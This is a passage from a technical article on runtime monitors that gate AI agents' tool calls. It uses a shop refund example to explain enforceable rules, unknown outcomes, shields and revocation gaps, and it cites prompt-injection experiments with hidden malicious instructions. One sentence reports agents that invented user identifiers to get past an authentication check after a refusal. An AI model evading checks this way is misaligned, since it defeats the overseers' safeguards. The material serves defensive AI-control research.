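For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run *x* breaks the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of *x* one at a time. At each step, the history and the proposed action match those of some compliant run, where transparency requires the gate to allow the action. The gate's decision depends only on the history and the proposed action, so it allows the action in *x* too. It therefore allows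 every action in *x* and the rule is broken, which contradicts the gate's soundness.

The gate also provides a program for deciding whether a finite sequence is acceptable. It leaves exactly the acceptable sequences unchanged, so the program only has to run the gate on a sequence and check whether the output matches the input.

#### Payments and confirmations

Ray applies this to the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation after it. The run *x* is a payment followed by nothing. The gate has to decide on the payment before it knows whether a confirmation will come:

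| Gate's decision on the payment | If the agent would have confirmed | If the agent never confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Correct | The rule is broken and the money is gone |
| Block | A compliant run has been blocked | Correct |

Substituting another action doesn't help, because a different action would alter the compliant run and an equivalent payment would raise the same problem. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate on irreversible actions cannot.

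#### A daily transfer cap

A limit on how much an agent may transfer to each recipient per day is enforceable. The gate keeps one counter for each pair of recipient and day, starting at zero. Suppose the cap is $500:

1. On Monday the agent proposes $300 for Alice. The total would be $300, so the gate allows the transfer and sets the counter to 300.
2. It proposes another $250. The total would be $550, so the gate blocks the transfer and leaves the counter at 300.
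3. It proposes $200. The total would be exactly $500, so the gate allows it.
4. On Tuesday, Alice has a new counter at zero.

The day has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could supply its own date could start a new counter at any time.

Transparency is a demanding standard for a monitor that works from observed state, because the monitor blocks a refund for order 17 until someone has read the delivery status, even though the refund may well comply. Ray's theorem assumes that the answers to the yes/no questions are available and correct, so it describes the most that a gate could enforce with good information. Some answers are unreliable, however. Another of Ray's example rules forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal data.

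### Replacing "eventually"

The simplest way to enforce the email rule is to have the shop's refund tool send the email itself, so the agent has no separate step to omit.

For longer tasks, the system can impose a deadline and carry out the final step itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent must attach to each call a machine-checkable proof that the contract's constraints will hold in every state consistent with what the agent can see. This is essentially the test over *K*, except that the agent must find the proof and the monitor only checks it.

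Between the agent's calls, the system runs a control step that the agent can't invoke. If the 30-day limit approaches with the job unfinished, this step closes the contract and returns the €300 fee that the system has been holding. Although the family isn't guaranteed a trip, the system can ensure that by the deadline the agency has either done the job or lost its claim to the fee. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but the closing procedure must work in time.

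A third possibility is to check a complete plan before any of it runs. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (2026), a security agent must have an incident ticket for its work and must resolve or escalate the ticket before it finishes. A step-by-step gate can't ensure that the agent will eventually resolve or escalate the ticket, but checking the whole plan shows whether it includes that step. If it doesn't, the agent can write a new plan before it has changed anything. This works better for agents that plan in advance than for those that choose each call after seeing the previous result.

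### Can a program analyze the rules?

A rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so a program that finds such rules would be useful. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set, even though enforcing the same rules is easy.

If rules can use counters, it may be impossible to determine in advance whether they will ever block a call. Two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program. Suppose each tool call advances the imitated program by one step, and the rules block the call that would make it halt. These rules block a call if and only if the program eventually halts, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program will halt. A gate can still enforce the rules easily, since it only has to compute one step per call.

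Ray identifies a restricted class of rules that a program can always analyze. The main restrictions are that counters never go down, rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. These make the search finite. With a $500 cap in whole dollars, all totals above $500 are equivalent, so the program needs to consider only 502 values (0 to 500, and "more than 500"). It also needs to consider only one recipient, because in any run that exceeds a cap, the transfers to a single recipient are enough to exceed it. The memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, but the analysis may take a long time.

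The class includes spending caps, rate limits, requirements to sign in before access, and bans on sending anything after the user revokes permission. The refund limit on order 17, as written, is outside the class because it compares a running total with the amount that customer paid, which varies by order. The monitor can still enforce this limit on every call, but Ray's guarantee that a program can analyze the rules no longer applies to it.

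#### Calls that contain programs

A related limit applies when the agent submits a whole script as one call and the monitor has to approve it in advance. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that also works for refunds. A script goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and issues a forbidden refund if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

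Watching the script run would catch the refund as soon as the script attempted it. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can approve every safe script in advance without also approving some unsafe ones. If scripts have a time limit, a checker can always be right, but it must spend about as long on some scripts as it would take to run them. Tether's method of running commands in a disposable copy of the file system therefore looks sensible. Such hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, so the proof matters most when someone is trying to defeat the checker.

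### What the agent does after a refusal

Ray shows why it can be misleading to estimate how a gate will perform by counting the calls it would have blocked in logs of an agent working without one. After a block the agent does something else, and the logs have no record of what it would do.

Ray's proof uses two simple systems, A and B, in which the agent makes two proposals and the judge gives every proposal the same score. In both systems, the first proposal is sometimes forbidden, and the second is always harmless if the gate allows the first. If the gate blocks the first, the second is still always harmless in A but sometimes forbidden in B. To rule out all violations, a gate therefore has to block only the first proposal in A but both in B. If each uncertain proposal has a 50% chance of being forbidden, the gate blocks an average of 0.5 harmless proposals per run in A and 1.0 in B. Logs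 from unguarded runs can't be used to detect this difference because they look identical for A and B.

Ray also ran a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 949 AgentDojo episodes with hidden malicious instructions, using language model judges as gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
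| 3B judge, stricter threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office software environment, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

To see whether blocking also created attacks, Ray reran 389 episodes and compared the same episode with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call can steer the agent into a different attack, which is plausible, but some of these cases could be due to chance. In these 389 episodes, 45 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent the first time and 38 the second, with nothing deliberately changed. Repeating the unguarded runs several times would show how many differences to expect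 from chance alone.

Other studies also find that outcomes depend heavily on what the agent does after a block, although they measure different things. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and the agent then completed the authorized action in 12 of those runs. The guard also blocked 9 authorized actions, none of which the agent ever completed. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports that 91.7% of blocked episodes ended in the intended safe state with one guard and 64.6% with a checklist-based guard. Agents did much worse in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), recovering from only about 5% to 21% of blocks, and guarded runs needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many tool calls.

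If a monitor soundly enforces a safety property, this feedback can't cause a forbidden call to run, because the monitor will block any forbidden call the agent proposes next. The feedback can still change how many tasks the agent completes, how often the monitor interrupts it, and whether the agent finds a harmful action that the rules don't cover. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that, after a refusal, invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Replaying new rules on old conversations, as NOMOS does, is a good way to find a rule that blocks the wrong calls, but it therefore can't predict how well the agent will work under the new rules.

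### Looking more than one call ahead

A call can satisfy every rule when it runs and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the shop pays refunds from an account that must never be overdrawn. The account holds $100, no deposits are due, and a standing order will pay a supplier $90 at midnight. The agent's $80 refund leaves $20, so the balance passes a check after the call. At midnight the balance falls to –$70, and refusing all the agent's later calls won't prevent it.

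Other calls break no rule but make the task impossible. If the shop refunds only to a saved card and the customer wants both a refund and their cards deleted, an agent that deletes the cards first can't issue the refund.

Ray's definition covers the standing order in principle, because it counts a sequence that can only end in a violation as unacceptable. But someone has to work out which sequences those are, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that current runtime monitors offer guarantees for only one step or a short horizon.

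#### Reachability certificates

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) compute such consequences in advance. They summarize everything that has happened as a short list of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission and whether someone has confirmed the change. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so the number of states is finite. A table called a shield lists the types of call the agent may make in each state. One type, HALT, is always available and hands control to a human.

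The method then calculates the highest probability of harm that any agent obeying the shield could cause. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be that probability when the system is in state *s* with *k* calls left. It is 1 in every unsafe state, and *V*₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the remaining states:

> *V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted calls *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that call *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible *s*′. Suppose an agent without permission to change production files can request it, and the request succeeds nine times in ten. Once it has permission, it can delete the files. With one call left, the risk is 1 if the agent has permission and 0 if it doesn't. With two calls left, the risk for an agent without permission is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, even though the request itself does no harm. Forbidding either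 the request or the deletion reduces this risk to 0.

In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the worst values consistent with those logs. If the logs contain too few examples of a call in some state, the method assumes the worst of the possible outcomes that engineers have listed. The resulting limit on risk holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, for every agent that obeys the shield, so an operator can replace the language model without recalculating it.

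To build a shield, an algorithm starts by permitting everything and forbids one call in one state at a time, giving priority to calls that the task doesn't need, until the risk is below a set limit. It always produces a shield within the limit, because in the worst case it permits only HALT, but it may forbid more than necessary.

#### Results

On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, Baheri and Wei built shields from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk was below both the calculated limit and the 10% target every time. The limits were conservative; for one shield, the limit was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

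They also built a file system in which harm required a sequence of calls, such as gaining write permission in production before confirmation and then deleting something. The logs came from a competent agent that never did this. A method that treated unseen outcomes as impossible therefore calculated zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. The new shield prevented all harm while forbidding 4.2% of state-call combinations. Forbidding every combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of them.

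Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same shield, with a hidden instruction to delete and email the production logs in some episodes. A blocked agent could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. These are the results for four of the seven agents, each over 150 episodes:

| Agent | Unsafe: no shield | Unsafe: shield | Success: no shield | Success: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
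| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded episodes. The 3B model did better with the shield because it tended to seek write permission before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked this, it went back for the confirmation. The 1.5B model always began with a forbidden attempt to change permissions and never completed the task, but its episodes always ended safely. The environment was simple, with at most ten executed calls per episode, so the results are weak evidence about how hard it would be to find a suitable list of facts for a real company's systems.

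#### Assumptions and dead ends

The guarantee depends on four assumptions about the system:

1. The listed facts and the current call determine the chances of what happens next, so the rest of the history makes no difference.
2. Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
3. The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
4. The system responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

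The standing order violates the third assumption because halting the agent doesn't stop the midnight payment. The shop could make the assumption hold by defining any state where the balance is less than tonight's payments as unsafe, but someone would have to anticipate the problem.

Baheri and Wei tested the first assumption by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. When they removed confirmation from the list of facts, the test found such a dependence in 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data. With the full list, it found none in 15, but a test on logs can't rule one out.

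The shield also gives only limited protection against dead ends. When choosing which calls to forbid, the algorithm tries to leave at least one route from the starting state to the goal, but it doesn't make the agent stay on that route. The agent could still delete the customer's cards before making the refund. MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, tracks progress more directly. It follows the agent's calls and their outcomes through a map of the task that marks which next calls are unsafe and which make progress, so it can steer the agent toward a call that makes progress.

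## What can be proved when an action's outcome cannot be seen?

The monitor permits the $80 refund on order 17, and the refund tool sends the request to the shop's payment provider, an outside company that pays out whatever the shop instructs. No reply arrives within thirty seconds, so the tool reports a timeout. The request may have been lost, or the provider may have paid the customer and its reply may have been lost. This is an unknown outcome, meaning that a call was sent but no reliable report shows whether it took effect. The customer is still waiting, so the agent proposes the $80 refund again.

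### Updating the possible states

To judge the new proposal, the monitor first has to bring *K*, its set of possible states, up to date. It does this in two steps:

1. For each state in *K*, collect every state that the call could have produced from it, including the states in which the call failed.
2. Keep only the states that fit what the monitor observed afterward.

In symbols:

> *K*′ = { *s*′ : the call can turn some *s* in *K* into *s*′, and *s*′ fits the observation }

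A call that can either work or fail produces two states from one, so *K* grows and stays larger until an observation removes some of the states. Before the call, every state in *K* had $0 refunded on order 17. The result then depends on what comes back:

| Observation after the $80 request | Refunds on order 17 in *K*′ |
|---|---|
| A receipt for $80 | $80 |
| An error that the provider sends only if it has not paid and never will | $0 |
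| A timeout | $0 or $80 |

A timeout can occur whether or not the payment went through, so the second step rules out neither outcome. The same is true of many error messages, because an "internal error" could come from a fault that happened after the payment.

The customer paid $120, and the monitor must now check each proposed refund against both totals.

| New refund | Total if the first one failed | Total if the first one worked | Decision |
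|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | $160 | Refuse |
| $41 | $41 | $121 | Refuse |
| $40 | $40 | $120 | Permit |

The monitor can therefore permit any refund up to 120 − 80 = $40 while the outcome is unknown. This would let the agent refund a $15 delivery charge on the same order, but it doesn't help a customer who wants the original $80.

After the timeout, the monitor must also refuse some calls that would be allowed if the refund had worked. Suppose the agent may email "your refund has been paid" only after a refund. *K* contains a state with no refund, so the monitor must refuse this email as well as a second refund.

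### A read that finds no refund

The agent could look up the provider's records. If they show an $80 refund, only one total is left and the question is settled. If they show no refund, it is tempting to conclude that the request failed, but the request might still be in flight, meaning that the shop has sent it and it may take effect later. The state therefore has to include whether a request is still on its way:

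- **Lost:** $0 refunded, and nothing on its way.
- **In flight:** $0 refunded, and an $80 request waiting somewhere.
- **Paid:** $80 refunded.

A reading of $0 removes "paid" and leaves the other two. Here is how a second refund could then go wrong:

1. At 10:00 the shop sends the request, which gets stuck in a queue at the provider.
2. At 10:01 the agent reads the provider's records, which correctly show $0 refunded.
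3. At 10:02 the agent sends a second $80 request, and the provider pays it immediately.
4. At 10:05 the queue clears and the provider pays the first request as well, for a total of $160.

The reading was accurate, and nobody else touched the order. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose system requires a proof with every call, note that a timeout does not establish that no matching record exists. They also note that a response may describe one version of a database. If the provider answers from a copy that lags behind its main records, an amount that has already been paid can still appear as $0.

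A reading of $0 would settle the matter if the monitor knew something more about the provider. For example, the provider might guarantee that it never carries out a request more than ten minutes after the shop sent it. A current reading of $0 at 10:11 would then rule out "in flight" as well. A provider that enforced the $120 limit itself would also solve the problem, because it would reject whichever request arrived second. (The shop's own database can do this with a conditional write, but here the money is moving somewhere else.)

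### Two histories that look the same

A cleverer monitor would not do any better with the same evidence. Consider two histories:

- **A:** The shop sends the request and the network loses it.
- **B:** The shop sends the request, the provider pays $80, and the network loses the reply.

In both histories, the monitor's record contains only a request at 10:00 and no reply. Its decision can depend only on that record, so it must treat a second $80 refund the same way in both. The refund is allowed in A but forbidden in B, so the monitor either permits a bad call in B or blocks a good call in A. Therefore, whenever two histories produce the same record and a call is allowed in only one of them, no monitor can both refuse every bad call and permit every good one.

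Deciding at random doesn't help. If the monitor permits the second refund with probability *p*, it wrongly permits the refund in B with probability *p* and wrongly blocks it in A with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Asking a language model to decide doesn't help either, unless the model has evidence that the monitor lacks.

Ray's proof about payments and confirmations has a similar form, but there the gate has a complete record of the past and can't predict what the agent will do next. Here the two histories already differ when the monitor decides. This case is more hopeful because a late receipt could still show which history occurred.

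Ciliberto and colleagues call a gate safe if it admits a call only when the call keeps to the contract from every state in which it might start, given what the agent can see. They prove that every safe gate admits only calls that pass the test over all those states. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it answers the complaint that the test is too cautious, because any gate that permits the second $80 refund on the same information is unsafe. A gate with better information, or a more precise description of what the refund tool can do, may be able to permit more.

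#### Observability in supervisory control

Control engineers studied this problem long before AI agents. In supervisory control theory, a supervisor observes a machine's sequence of events and can prevent some of them, such as a valve opening. It may be unable to observe others, such as a part breaking inside the machine. In 1988, Feng Lin and Murray Wonham gave two conditions for a supervisor to achieve exactly the behavior its designer wants. The behavior must be what they called observable, meaning that two sequences that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions about the same next event. It must also be controllable, meaning that the supervisor never needs to prevent an event it cannot control.

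The shop's refund rule fails the first condition. The shop wants to allow a second $80 refund after history A but not after history B. The supervisor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as "no second $80 refund after a timeout", because that rule gives the same answer in both histories.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, apply much the same idea to agents that test websites for security holes. Their monitor sees attributes of each network request, such as its destination, method and size, but not the content. Two requests can therefore look identical to the monitor even though one hides a stolen password in its body, and the monitor can't block that one and allow the other. David and colleagues state a theorem that a monitor enforces exactly the safety properties that depend only on visible attributes. However, they assume each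 direction of this claim as a premise, so the theorem is best read as a list of what one would have to prove about a particular monitor.

#### The two generals problem

A classic puzzle shows why adding more acknowledgments doesn't remove the doubt. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but can't be sure the message arrived. The second sends back a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived. The first can acknowledge the confirmation but can't be sure that the acknowledgment arrived either.

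No fixed exchange of messages can guarantee that both generals attack or neither does, unless they never attack. Suppose some exchange did lead both to attack, and take the shortest one. Its last message might not arrive. The general who sent it cannot tell and attacks anyway, so the other general must also attack without it. A shorter exchange would therefore have worked, which is a contradiction. If the shortest exchange has no messages, the generals attack without having communicated.

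The shop and its provider face a similar problem if they want a guarantee, before they start, that their records will agree by a certain time. But the monitor needs less than the generals do, because it can act without confirming that the provider knows the shop has the receipt. One trustworthy receipt is enough for the monitor to rule out history A and proceed. Nothing can guarantee that a receipt will arrive by a deadline, but in practice most receipts do arrive.

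### When a successful reply is not enough

An outcome can also be unknown when every reply reports success, if the replies describe only an early stage of the work. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study what happens when a company withdraws an agent's permission to use some tools. Gateways in front of the tools keep their own copies of the permission, so the withdrawal has to reach each one. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide the process into six stages:

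- **C0:** The issuer of the permission records the withdrawal.
- **C1:** The issuer's system queues a notice.
- **C2:** A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiving server checks the notice and stores it permanently.
- **C4:** Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and issues a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden change goes through any of the gateways during a set period.

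The withdrawal is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. Their first proposition is that if a fault can stop the notice between the receiving server and a gateway, no method that looks only at C0 to C3 can reliably decide whether the withdrawal is complete. The proof constructs two cases:

1. The receiving server stores the notice, all the gateways apply it, and they refuse every later call.
2. The receiving server stores the same notice, but the handover to one gateway fails. That gateway still has the old permission and lets a call through, which changes something.

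The evidence from C0 to C3 is the same in both cases, so the method must give the same answer. "Complete" is wrong in the second case, and any other answer fails to certify the first as complete. The argument is the same as for histories A and B, except that here the sender has received an acknowledgment.

Liu and colleagues then produced the second case on real machines. They used 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways and two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways. A network rule cut one receiving server off from its gateways but left everything else connected. After the withdrawal, a test program sent 225 calls that the gateways should have refused. The cut-off server had reported success and stored the notice, yet its four gateways let through all 112 calls that reached them, and each call changed a file or a database. With normal delivery, the gateways let none through.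 The results were the same in all 30 repetitions and in another 30 on a second set of servers.

The figure of 112 out of 225 (49.8%) is the share of calls that the researchers had assigned to the cut-off gateways. The experiment shows that the gap exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary systems. The numbers were less predictable in a test where a live agent chose its own calls in ten file and database tasks. With the fault, the system allowed 344 calls after the withdrawal, and 145 changes took place. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent tried.

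Payments also go through stages, so a reply of "accepted" from the provider may mean only that the refund is queued. In that case, the monitor must keep the states in which the customer never gets the money. The monitor must determine which stage a reply describes before it removes any states.

Liu and colleagues point out that evidence from C4 and C5 distinguishes the two cases, and so would a stronger assumption about the system. If messages always arrived within a known time, the issuer could wait. If gateways were fail-closed, refusing calls whenever they lost contact with the receiving server, a failed handover would block the agent rather than leave it with its old permission. Even full evidence supports only a limited conclusion, because it covers only the listed gateways and calls during the chosen period.

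### Assumptions about what a tool can do

The set of possible states, *K*, is only as reliable as the description of the tool's effects. The update from $0 to "$0 or $80" assumes that an $80 refund call can only refund $80 or nothing. If the refund tool resends its request without reporting it whenever the provider is slow, the provider might pay twice, and *K* should include $160.

#### Seeing every effect

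David and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their Effect Observability Assumption. They first list the kinds of effects that matter, which in their example are network requests, file operations and starting programs. They then assume that every real effect of these kinds appears to the monitor as a correctly described event before it happens. In practice, this requires three things:

1. Each real effect produces a correct event.
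2. Each event reaches the monitor before the effect takes place, and the effect can't go ahead if the monitor refuses it.
3. The event lists every disclosure of sensitive data that the operator wants to control.

The right place for the monitor depends on the rules it enforces. A hook in the operating system can detect that a program is connecting to a server, but encryption prevents it from distinguishing a request that reads a page from one that submits a form. A rule that permits only reading therefore needs a monitor where the request is still unencrypted, such as in a wrapper around the tool.

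Under this assumption, David and colleagues prove in Lean that the events their monitor allows always satisfy the contract, even if an attacker controls the model. The proof considers one event at a time. An empty history satisfies the contract, a refused event leaves the history unchanged, and an allowed event has passed the monitor's check.

Their monitor adds an event to its history when it allows the event, without waiting for the outcome. If the shop treated refunds on order 17 as a budget of $120, the monitor would count the first $80 as soon as it allowed the request. It would then refuse another $80 and permit $40, as the test over *K* does. This works because past events can only use up a budget in these contracts, so the worst effect of counting a failed refund is that the monitor may refuse a later one that would have fit the budget. The same method would be unsafe for the rule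 about the confirmation email, because the monitor would count a failed refund as completed and let the agent tell the customer that the money had been paid.

#### Why the tool's code doesn't settle it

The monitor has to watch for a tool's effects because, as David and colleagues show, no general method can work them out from the tool's code. This is impossible for the same reason that no program can analyze every rule set. A tool could run any program and attempt a forbidden action only after that program finishes, so recognizing every harmless tool would mean solving Turing's halting problem.

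The monitor can instead intercept each effect as the tool attempts it, which requires no prediction. For order 17, the monitor can detect the request leaving, but not what happens at the provider, where it can't intercept effects.

#### Keeping actual effects within requested ones

To reason about the provider, the monitor needs an upper limit on what its own request can cause. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the condition as follows:

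> Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

Here Req(*a*) is the set of effects that action *a* requests, as checked by the monitor, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set it actually causes when the system is in state *S*. In their model, a user sets a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do, and the agent's current permissions always stay below it. The monitor admits an action only if the requested effects are within those permissions. The guarantee then follows in one line:

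> actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current permissions ⊆ the user's ceiling

The theorem also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any helper agents stay under a user's ceiling too. None of this requires knowing how an action turned out. If the shop lets its agent refund up to $80 and the request times out, the result is still within the ceiling.

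Most of the difficulty is in the first inclusion. Zhang and Zhang study agents that change over time, and they note that a tool's outer wrapper can stay the same while the remote service behind it changes. For example, a refund tool that was safe last month may now resend slow requests. They list some ways to enforce the condition, such as routing calls through a proxy or tracing system calls, but they don't choose one or measure how often the condition fails.

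The description of each effect also needs enough detail. Zhang and Zhang describe an effect by its type and the resources it touches. If the shop recorded only "refund, order 17", one payment of $80 and two payments of $80 would count as the same effect, and the condition would hold even if the customer received $160. The shop would have to include the amount and treat each payment as a separate effect.

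### Counting a pending call as if it had worked

Ciliberto and colleagues combine these ideas in a ledger for payments whose outcome may be unknown. Their example is an agent that pays merchants through a provider that issues payment instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. Each payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proves that the amounts already in the ledger plus the new amount are within the budget.
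2. The system adds the new payment to the ledger, with a fresh identifier, a recipient and a limit.
3. Only then does it ask the provider to issue the instruction.
4. If no reply arrives, the entry stays.

Step 2 must come before step 3. If the system waited for a receipt before recording a payment, the provider could charge the account before the ledger showed the payment, and the agent could spend the same money again in the meantime. If the system crashes between steps 2 and 3, the ledger contains a payment that was never sent. This wastes some of the budget but can't cause spending to exceed it.

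For each payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the limit in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the limit that the provider issued, and *a*ⱼ the amount actually charged. The ledger is safe as long as

> *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ for every payment *j*.

Adding these up shows that the total charged is at most the ledger total, which the agent has proved is within the budget. This holds at every moment, including while a request is in flight and after the contract ends, so a charge that arrives a week late is already covered.

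Applied to order 17 with a budget of $120, the ledger gives the results derived earlier from *K*:

| Proposed refund | Already in the ledger | New total | Decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $80 | Permit | Timeout |
| $80 | $80 | $160 | Refuse | Nothing leaves the shop |
| $40 | $80 | $120 | Permit | Receipt |

The two parts of the inequality rest on different parties. The system itself ensures that *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ, by keeping the account's credentials away from the agent and always recording before sending. The provider has to ensure that *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ, fees included. If it sometimes lets charges run slightly over the limit, the ledger must record the limit plus that margin. An ordinary refund service that might pay the same request twice doesn't meet the condition, and then no amount of care on the shop's side can make the proof hold. (A retry in this design reuses the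 payment's identifier as an idempotency key, which the next section takes up.)

Ciliberto and colleagues' design never removes or reduces an entry, so an agent with a budget of €2,000 whose €900 hotel booking times out has only €1,100 left for the rest of the contract, even if the hotel never received the booking. A practical system should be able to release the money once the provider has permanently cancelled the instruction.

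### Do the possible states multiply until everything is blocked?

Suppose twenty refund requests to the payment provider time out within an hour. Each refund may or may not have gone through, so there are about a million possible combinations of outcomes. One might expect the monitor either to run out of time checking them or to find that every call is forbidden in at least one.

The computation is usually manageable. For a spending limit, the monitor needs only the worst case, which the ledger stores as a single total no matter how many payments are pending. If a refund on one order can't change another order, timeouts on other orders don't affect order 17.

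Being blocked is a more serious concern. If the $40 refund on order 17 also times out, the possible totals are $0, $40, $80 and $120, and the monitor can't permit another dollar, even though the customer may have received nothing. By the indistinguishability argument, the only ways to avoid this are to get more information or accept some risk.

How quickly this happens depends on how narrowly the monitor can describe each call's effects. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that can act outside the monitor, for example by paying from the account directly. If the monitor counts everything the agent might do among the possible outcomes of every call, and those outcomes always include a violation, no call can pass. The system would still be safe, as long as its own background process can run safely, but it couldn't do any work. They recommend removing the agent's direct access, which makes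 the set of outcomes small enough for useful calls to pass.

The number of states a proof must cover also grows with the time before the call runs. In their system, the agent specifies how many background steps may occur before the call, and the proof must hold in every state those steps could produce. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time to find a proof but makes the proof harder to find.

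If outside changes have a known maximum speed, the monitor can leave a margin for them. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is $100, the jobs cost at most $2 a minute, shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes, and the monitor reads the bill every 10 minutes. If the monitor waits until the next reading to start a shutdown, up to 15 minutes could pass before the jobs stop, and the bill could rise by $30. The monitor can therefore leave the jobs running if the bill is at most $70, and must shut them down if it is higher. This keeps the total within $100 even though the exact bill is unknown between readings.

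So the objection holds for calls with unlimited effects, such as an unrestricted shell command that times out. But when a call's effects are narrow, an unknown outcome uses up only part of a limit.

### Permitting calls that are probably safe

Some possible states are very unlikely. If almost every timed-out refund turns out to have failed, a shop might reasonably find it excessive to refuse the second $80 refund. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that calculates an upper bound on the probability that a call breaks the policy, and allows the call if that bound is below a chosen threshold.

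They developed the method for uncertain classifiers, such as a program that estimates whether a message contains confidential information. In their example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. The classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of being confidential and the second a 25% chance. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as harmless would clear both messages and allow the call. But the chance that *at least one* is confidential is higher than either figure:

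- If the two are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%.
- If they are never both confidential, it is 45% + 25% = 70%.

The new monitor uses the worst case, 70%, and blocks the call.

Not assuming independence is an advantage for timeouts, because a single outage tends to affect many requests in the same way. Suppose five refunds are pending, each has at most a 10% chance of having worked, and the shop's account can cover any four but not all five. If the refunds were independent, the chance that all five worked would be at most 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If one fault lost all five replies, that chance could be as high as 10%.

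An exact calculation needs a separate variable for every combination of facts, so it becomes too slow as the number of facts grows. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller optimization problem that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case. It can be too high, and the monitor then blocks some calls it could have allowed. On benchmarks for agents that use tools and a command line, they report that their method balances security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

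To apply this to order 17, the shop needs an estimate of how often a timed-out refund has worked. Suppose it investigates 1,000 past timeouts and finds that none of the refunds had worked. The statistical method that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for tool failures gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance that a timed-out refund worked, with 95% confidence. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor would permit the second $80 refund.

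The shop gives up the guarantee about each call. Even if the estimate is right, 10,000 such decisions could lead to about 30 double refunds. A shop may accept that, since each one returns only $40 more than the customer paid. The same odds would be much less acceptable for a command that deletes customer records.

The estimate could also be wrong during an outage, when it matters most. The 1,000 past timeouts might all have come from network faults that lost the request. If the provider then has an outage in which it processes payments but can't send replies, nearly every timed-out refund will have worked, and the 0.3% figure will be useless.

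The method also assumes that tool failures occur independently of what an attacker does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues let the attacker know the failure rates, but leave testing this assumption for later work. It is plausible for a classifier that reads only trusted text, but harder to defend for a refund service on the public internet. A customer who could delay the provider's replies could make a request time out after the refund had gone through, ask for it again, and be paid twice whenever they liked.

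## What should the system do after an unknown outcome?

The payment provider may or may not have paid the $80 refund on order 17, so the monitor can't permit a second one, and the customer is still waiting. The system has six options, most of which depend on something only the provider can offer.

| Move | What the provider must offer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
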